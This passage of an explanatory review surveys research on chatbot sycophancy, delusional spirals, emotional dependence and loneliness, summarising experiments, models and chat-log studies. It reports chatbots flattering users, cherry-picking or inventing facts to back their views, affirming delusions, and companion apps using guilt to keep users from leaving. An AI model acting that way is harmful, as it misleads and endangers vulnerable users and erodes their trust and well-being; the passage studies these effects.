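| $200 | $100 | $300 and $700 | $350 and $650 | $300 |
| $100 | $0 | $400 and $600 | $350 and $650 | $300 |
| $300 | $0 | $200 and $800 | $250 and $750 | $500 |

In the third row, people converge even though they don't notice the flattery. In this model, the gap widens only when the unexpected shift is more than half of the original gap. This happens in the last row, where the chatbot recommends something more extreme than the user had in mind. The convergence in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that people correct for flattery, because mild, unnoticed flattery would also have produced it.

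Differences between users are better evidence. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than people who used them less, as the model predicts if experience teaches them what to expect. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't measure how much flattery anyone expected. Other findings suggest that people are unlikely to correct for the flattery, because they don't notice the bias. Participants in the political experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, and many of those in Cheng's experiments called them objective.

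Even if users correct for flattery, the correction would fail when a chatbot became more sycophantic than they were used to. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have misled people this way, at least until they noticed the change. New users would have no experience to go by. Someone who has learned to ignore a chatbot's praise for their essays might still believe what it says about their marriage. The model also assumes that the chatbot has the same evidence for both users, which isn't true when two sisters tell it different stories.

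### Do users want more agreement?

If people prefer agreement, companies have a reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic than the ones in these experiments. To see whether this is happening, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024. But the comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic choices, so it is weak evidence about quarrels, long conversations or chatbots that remember their users.

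Participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot, and those in the political experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

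Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. The model mattered more, since participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

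These results are consistent with each other if people like a moderate amount of agreement. The experiments that found a preference for sycophancy compared it with less agreeable chatbots, which disapproved, challenged people or had the affirming language removed. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot that was already about as agreeable as those on the market, and people didn't want more. The complaints about the GPT-4o update also suggest a limit. The subject may matter too, because people with a personal problem may want more support than people estimating a tax bill. No experiment has offered people with a personal problem more agreement than ordinary chatbots give.

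Companies would then have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic than they are now, but they might lose users if they made chatbots much less sycophantic. Not everyone would leave, though. In the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45 per cent of people chose one of the two less agreeable chatbots, and those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

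## How can a conversation with a chatbot strengthen a false belief?

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for everyday office work. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe and had to free his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Torres had no history of mental illness, according to the press report from which *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) takes the case. The paper also mentions Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued.

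Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 when Chandra's team wrote, and press reports had linked at least 14 deaths to them. Reports to a support group can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI has said that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) puts that at about half a million people. But some people are psychotic or manic in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and the figure doesn't show how many of these users a chatbot made worse.

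Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in only a small fraction of mental health patients (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*). Of these cases, 61 per cent involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The true number of cases may be higher, since a record mentions a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a clinician asked.

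### A conversation as a series of updates

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a delusional spiral, in which a person grows more confident in a false belief during a conversation. Suppose Anna wonders whether her sister cares about her, and her sister does. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. Anna voices a view. If she is 70 per cent sure that her sister doesn't care, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so and a 30 per cent chance that she says the opposite.
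2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports the fact correctly. A sycophantic one mentions whatever best supports the view Anna has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. Anna updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a belief. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

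With two possibilities, Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if her sister doesn't care / chance of the fact if she does).

For example, a missed birthday has a probability of 3/5 if her sister doesn't care and 2/5 if she does. Hearing of it multiplies the odds that her sister doesn't care by 1.5. A fact that points the other way divides those odds by 1.5, so the combined effect of the facts depends only on how many more point one way than the other.

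| Extra facts pointing to the falsehood | Odds of the falsehood | Anna's belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

No single fact in this example is strong evidence. Anna reasons correctly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot picks its facts at random.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It became reliably more common when just 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half the users became deluded. Fully sycophantic replies contain no information about the truth, so the outcome depends on which view the user happens to voice first. A chatbot that made random errors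 instead of flattering ones also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't depend on what the user had just said.

### Misleading someone with true facts

A chatbot can mislead Anna by inventing evidence, but it can also mislead her without ever lying if it always picks facts that support what she already believes.

Let p be her belief that her sister doesn't care. If she voices this view, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If she voices the opposite view, she hears a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The overall chance that she hears a misleading fact is therefore

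0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p.

When Anna is undecided, 40 per cent of the facts she hears are misleading, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so at first she is more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. But once her belief in the false claim exceeds about 71 per cent, she hears more misleading facts than accurate ones on average. At 90 per cent belief, 59 per cent of the facts she hears are misleading.

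Three extra misleading facts are enough to take her past this turning point, and that can happen by chance early in the conversation. By the same arithmetic, about 15 in 100 users who start at 50 per cent and keep talking eventually become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 with an impartial chatbot. Most users of the cherry-picking chatbot become sure of the truth instead, because it supports accurate beliefs just as readily.

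This part of the model is consistent with the experiments on political opinions and number-guessing, in which one-sided evidence made real people more confident in their views.

### Would honesty or a warning help?

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies: limiting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic. In the model, warned users know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but they have to estimate how often the chatbot replies that way as the conversation goes on. The table shows how much sycophancy it took to make delusion more common than with an impartial chatbot.

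| | User who trusts the chatbot | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | 10% of replies or more | 10% to 50% of replies |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | 10% of replies or more | 20% of replies or more |

Warning users about flattery and limiting the chatbot to true facts each made delusion rarer, but neither eliminated it. Warned users cope well with a chatbot that constantly flatters them and makes things up, because the pattern soon becomes obvious. Moderate flattery is harder to detect. Warned users were also misled more often by a chatbot limited to true facts than by one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

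The paper's title makes the result for warned users sound more alarming than it is. If Anna understands the chatbot correctly and applies Bayes' rule, she will rarely be wrong when she is 99 per cent sure. If she starts undecided, her chance of reaching 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The large effects occur in users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Even a small risk per person matters when a product is this popular, and Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

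### What the model leaves out

Torres almost certainly didn't start out thinking it 50 per cent likely that the universe was false. If he had put it at 1 in 1,000, he would have needed 29 extra misleading facts to become 99 per cent sure. He would also almost never have voiced the false view, so the model's chatbot would nearly always have supported the true one. The model explains how someone already in doubt can become certain, but it makes it almost impossible for someone who finds an idea outlandish to spiral into believing it. Something else has to make the idea seem plausible first, such as a drug, a lack of sleep or a chatbot that introduces the idea itself.

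In the model, Anna also has no other source of information. In reality, her sister might ring up, or a friend might disagree with the chatbot. Anna treats every fact as new evidence, whereas a real person may notice that a fifth example of a cancelled visit adds little to the first four.

Chandra and colleagues' model shows that a person need not be gullible or irrational to end up in a spiral. Their claim that its ideal user sets an upper limit on how well real people can resist isn't quite right, since someone who ignores chatbots is safer than someone who carefully updates on every reply.

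### What the chat logs show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied spirals in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated logs with 390,447 messages. The researchers found the participants through the Human Line Project and media contacts. At least ten had mostly used GPT-4o. Many came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, or developed mystical pseudoscientific theories.

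The researchers had a language model mark a message as endorsing a delusion if it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. The model marked 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots'. The labels are imperfect. When the model marked a user's message this way, most human raters agreed in only 67 per cent of cases, and the raters often disagreed among themselves.

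A statistical model then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of a later one. Influence could follow four paths, and it faded on each as the conversation went on. The half-life is how many turns the person or chatbot being influenced takes before the effect falls by half.

| Path | Strength at first | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the user to the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
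| From the chatbot to the user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| From the user to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| From the chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column includes the build-up from earlier messages, which happens when a new delusional message arrives before the effect of the previous one has faded. Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages built up far more, partly because it produced delusional messages so often. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this effect alone multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least seven.

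Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the first push. Chandra's model has no such mechanism. If Anna voices a doubt in that model, the chatbot supports her doubt in its next reply. In the logs, however, a chatbot that had endorsed a theory tended to keep endorsing it. This makes sense, because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

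The team also tested whether chatbots only echo delusions that would have developed anyway, by predicting a user's next message from earlier ones. The predictions were clearly better when they included the chatbot's messages as well as the user's own. If the chatbot were only echoing the user, its messages should not have improved the predictions.

This is evidence of influence, but not proof. If a manic episode builds up over an evening, the user's messages may become more delusional, and the chatbot's replies could predict the change without causing it. The chatbot's apparent influence on itself may also partly reflect the topic, since a conversation that stays on one mystical theory for fifty messages gives the chatbot repeated chances to endorse it. The sample included only people who had come to serious harm, so it can't show how often similar conversations end with the user dismissing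 the idea. The analysis also left out refusals and corrections, which might have slowed the spirals.

Some of the conversations appeared to start as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into sincere belief. This may be one way an outlandish belief gets started, since a user can write a story about a false universe without believing in it. Once the story fills the conversation, the chatbot continues it, and a user who begins to wonder whether it is true may get no sign that the fiction has ended.

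### Can a chatbot correct itself?

If a chatbot's earlier replies keep a delusion going, a single correction may not stop it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, with simulated users. The models affirmed delusional claims in conversation but correctly criticised the same claims when shown them on their own. When Luthra told a model to be honest, or that its replies had made the user more confident, it challenged the delusion. Once the simulated user returned to the delusion, the models he describes went back to affirming it within a few turns.

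Luthra thinks that a model's earlier affirming replies outweigh a brief correction. This would fit the pattern in the logs, but he hasn't tested it. His experiments were small, and most used only one model. They suggest that telling a model to stop agreeing can work temporarily, and that a developer who checked only the next reply would overestimate the effect.

Whether it is safe for a chatbot to agree with a user also depends on what the user believes. In simulated conversations, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that the longer a chatbot went on accepting a deluded user's premises, the worse its replies scored for safety (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was distressed but not deluded, accepting the premises was associated with slightly safer replies (+0.26). For example, a chatbot can safely accept that Anna is hurt by her sister's cancellation and help her cope, but accepting her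 claim that her sister is sending her coded messages could strengthen a false belief. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with less safe replies to both deluded and distressed users.

### Testing the product people use

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, which lets software send messages to a model automatically. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared API and website conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. For the website tests, research assistants copied each message across by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing delusions,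 pushing back and suggesting outside help.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o praised a user with suspicions about vaccines for "structured scrutiny" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials. GPT-5 still flattered the user about once per reply, more often than it pushed back. The two models suggested outside help at similar rates, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user who is getting worse needs help most.

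Tests through the API misrepresented how both models behaved on the website. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. API results also changed over time. A test in August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts and the same API model in October, the ratio had reversed. A test result can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

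A later comparison by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found large differences between products. They had several chatbots talk to an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the conversation down.

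All of these tests measure what chatbots write, not how it affects the people who read it. Simulated users may also behave unrealistically. One kept chatting with GPT-5 while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that earlier tests of delusional conversations were not based on logs from real users.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

In the psychiatric condition *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it because its training rewarded agreement, and the person then states it more firmly. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging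 psychosis or mania.

To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 short conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that paranoia can escalate in the text of a conversation, but the "user" was a language model, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

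The paper also explains why people with a mental illness may be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. In Chandra's model, each fact would then count for more. If each fact tripled the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, five extra misleading facts, rather than twelve, would make Anna 99 per cent sure. Many people with psychiatric conditions are also isolated, so they have fewer friends who might contradict the chatbot.

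In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that the term "AI psychosis" wrongly lumps together people with different illnesses, and even people who aren't ill. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot, or believes a false statement it made, has not necessarily lost touch with reality. Two people who both believe that a chatbot is a god may have different disorders and need different treatment. Delusions have also long involved new technology. In 1810 a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

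Augustin and colleagues accept this history but suggest that a chatbot may differ from Matthews's air loom because it can reply, supply new details, interpret events and adapt the story to the user's life. They describe a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a Chinese restaurant receipt. It reportedly found references to his mother and to intelligence agencies.

Nielsen and Osler also reject the comparison with *folie à deux*, because in the classic condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic, and a chatbot can't be psychotic. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it does little to weaken the case for the feedback loop Dohnány and colleagues describe, which requires only that the chatbot's replies strengthen what the user says. They say they use words like "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for the role it plays in the conversation.

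Nielsen and Osler worry about something broader than false beliefs, which they call "existential drift". Other people normally help correct our sense of reality because they have their own views and sometimes resist ours. A chatbot can feel like another person while mostly returning the user's own view. The user might then feel in touch with a shared world while withdrawing into a private one, even without a clear delusion. The idea fits some of the reported cases but would be hard to measure.

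### What caused the illness?

A chatbot could start a psychosis in a healthy person or worsen an existing one. People who are becoming ill may also be drawn to chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) describes as equally plausible that vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then worsens the illness. These possibilities can look alike in a news report, and even detailed medical cases often have several possible causes.

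*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, so the chatbot may have slowed his recovery but can't explain how he became ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case in which drugs had brought on a man's mania before a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Torres was also taking a drug, ketamine, which can itself make the world seem unreal. Augustin and colleagues cite another patient who relapsed after going back to a chatbot, but who had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

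Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, their popularity should have produced many more cases. This counts against a common effect on healthy people but doesn't rule out a rare one, because hardly anyone has been counting cases. In August 2026, *Playing with the dials of belief* called such cases presumably infrequent but noted that no studies were monitoring them across a population. The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt could mean that chatbots help to bring on psychosis, or that people whose illness nobody has recognised yet are the least protected from a chatbot's replies.

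Chandra and colleagues count five wrongful death suits against AI companies that are linked to delusional spirals. Nielsen and Osler describe suits over the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked intensively with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". According to Kirgis and colleagues, AI companies have suggested that they are trying to curb such behaviour but tend to dismiss the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. The claims in these suits are allegations, and a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot need not involve a delusion. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, conclude that nobody has yet established a direct causal link between chatbots and such deaths.

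An experiment could settle the question, but as Mehta and colleagues say, it would be unethical to try to give people delusions. Researchers might instead use changes in the chatbots. GPT-5 reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o in the website tests, so if chatbots bring on or worsen psychosis, cases involving ChatGPT should have become rarer per user as people moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Checking this would require hospitals to ask every patient with psychosis about chatbots, and OpenAI to disclose how many people used each model and when.

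## Do chatbots reinforce emotional patterns and dependence?

Most people who confide in a chatbot never develop a delusion. Anna could have an accurate view of her sister and still be unable to settle in the evening until she has talked to the chatbot. Researchers call this emotional dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

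### How many people turn to chatbots for company

Estimates vary widely because they count different things. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, which is more than a million people. The estimate is based on what users write, so it misses anyone who feels attached but doesn't say so.

Surveys measure use rather than attachment. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also found 33 per cent, but among British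 adults who had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, so a single conversation after a break-up would count. Only 8 per cent used AI this way weekly and 4 per cent daily, and most used a general-purpose chatbot rather than one designed for companionship.

### Reassurance, co-rumination and replacement

Suppose Anna worries that her sister is angry and asks the chatbot whether a short text message sounds cold. It tells her that the message looks normal, and her anxiety drops. Because asking brought relief, she asks again the next time she feels anxious, and she never finds out that the worry would have faded on its own. This can happen even if the chatbot isn't sycophantic and its answer is accurate. The chatbot will keep answering kindly however often she asks, whereas a friend who heard the same question five times in an evening would lose patience,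 which might hurt Anna but would also interrupt the habit.

Co-rumination prolongs distress. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002 for friends who repeatedly go over the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on the bad feelings. Among the children and teenagers she studied, those who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Anna writes that she is hurt, the chatbot replies that anyone would be and asks what hurt most, and an hour later she feels understood but worse. Only Anna's problems come up, so the comparison with two friends is only partial.

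A chatbot can also replace human contact because it is always available. Anna might tell it about the cancelled visit instead of ringing a friend. The same can happen with practical questions. If she asks the chatbot for a recipe instead of her mother, she also misses whatever else they would have talked about.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known experiment on these effects, Fang's team at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was in one of nine groups, which paired a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for.

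The trial randomly assigned each participant a voice and topics, but participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The table shows estimated differences in end-of-trial scores, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and, in the first three rows, time spent.

| Comparison | Decided by chance? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
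|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

"Problematic use" means compulsive use that harms other parts of life. People who talked to the chatbot for longer also socialised less with other people. The differences between the groups are small on a loneliness scale that runs from 1 to 4, and they don't support the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot makes people more dependent.

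Even the comparisons between voice and text are only partly randomised, because people with a voice chatbot used it for longer and the analysis then compared people with equal usage time. Someone who types for six minutes a day is an unusually keen user of the text version, while six minutes is about average for the engaging voice version.

Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

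### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The link between time spent using chatbots and loneliness attracted the most attention, but it could arise even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half are lonely. Lonely people have more reason to look for company, so 40 of them become heavy users, compared with 10 of the others. As a result, 80 per cent of heavy users are lonely (40 of 50), compared with 40 per cent of everyone else (60 of 150). Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavy use. Moving to a new city, for example, could leave someone with fewer friends nearby and more empty evenings to spend with a chatbot.

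Fang's team controlled for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem. That adjustment can't account for changes during the month, such as a break-up in the second week that makes someone lonelier and leads them to use the chatbot more often.

Surveys taken at one point in time are even weaker evidence. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but its researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Using AI for companionship also isn't always linked to feeling worse. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions reported higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely.

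Following the same people over time can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

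*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, for about a year. Continued companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrects for this statistically, but the later well-being of the other 743 is unknown.

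To find out whether chatbots cause loneliness, researchers have to randomly assign who uses one, or how much each person uses it. Other possible causes of loneliness, such as break-ups and house moves, will then be about equally common in each group. Researchers also need to follow people long enough for habits to form, and keep track of those who drop out.

### Making a chatbot more or less friendly

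Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

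At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

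About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. This isn't a rate of addiction, because the researchers sorted everybody into one of four patterns by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, so small changes could count. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one extra person showed the pattern. The effects were strongest for a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that version than to the warmest one.

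The friendlier versions slightly improved people's mood after a conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a month later, and will miss users' attachment to it.

The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics. Those who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This result and the slight increase in loneliness among people who discussed personal topics in Fang's trial are both consistent with co-rumination. But neither trial tested whether people and chatbots were dwelling on distress, and reflecting on gratitude is hardly rumination. When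 Kirk's team compared participants with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, the people who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed emotional matters had stayed about the same.

Sycophantic chatbots may make people less satisfied with their social lives. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. The sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and a statistical analysis suggests this explains part of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate test, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot also felt less need to discuss the matter with someone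 close to them. People who feel that way regularly may eventually contact their friends less, but the three-week trial was too short to show whether they do.

Not every chatbot is especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. The same paper describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement. The strength of a habit may therefore depend partly on whether a company designs its product to keep people using it.

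### Taking the chatbot away

As more people use chatbots, participants who have never used one are getting harder to find. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the most common services.

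People who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general well-being didn't change, and they worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely, although about three in ten participants had dropped out by then.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result suggests that ChatGPT can replace contact with other people even when it isn't used for companionship. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead. Others had more free time or fewer distractions, which might also have happened if they had given up another app.

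The drop in loneliness after people stopped using AI did not depend on how much time they normally spent with it each day. If longer use caused the loneliness of heavy users in Fang's trial, we might expect heavy users to benefit most from stopping. They didn't, which is some evidence that lonely people were choosing to use chatbots more.

The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up chatbots for two weeks may have expected to see more of their friends and answered accordingly. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but the effect is small enough for modest errors to matter.

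### Relief and treatment

Chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. But in a longer trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-term students were asked to text a student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. These findings can both be true if the relief fades between conversations, as the improvement in mood did in Kirk's trial. Texting may also have helped students make a friend, which the chatbot couldn't do.

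The evidence for benefit is stronger for chatbots designed as treatments. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen further among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can show whether it is better than no treatment, but not how it compares with a human therapist or with regular attention of any kind. Hopkins and colleagues cite two later reviews that combine many randomised trials and also suggest that purpose-built chatbots can reduce such symptoms.

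The researchers warn against applying these results to ChatGPT or Gemini, which companies didn't design or test as treatments. The difference matters most for reassurance. A therapist treating Anna's anxiety might ask her to leave a worry unanswered for an hour and see what happens, and a therapy chatbot could do the same. A general-purpose chatbot will usually just answer her question. None of these trials measured whether the relief from an answer brings people back with the same worry, so reassurance-seeking remains the least tested of the three mechanisms. Chat logs with timestamps could show how soon users ask again.

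## Why do people accept wrong advice from machines, and does reliance weaken skill?

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot how much tax she owes, and it leaves out an allowance she claims every year. If she copies its figure into the form, she has over-relied on it, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. If she lets the chatbot do the sums every year, she may also forget how to do them herself.

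### Two errors in the cockpit

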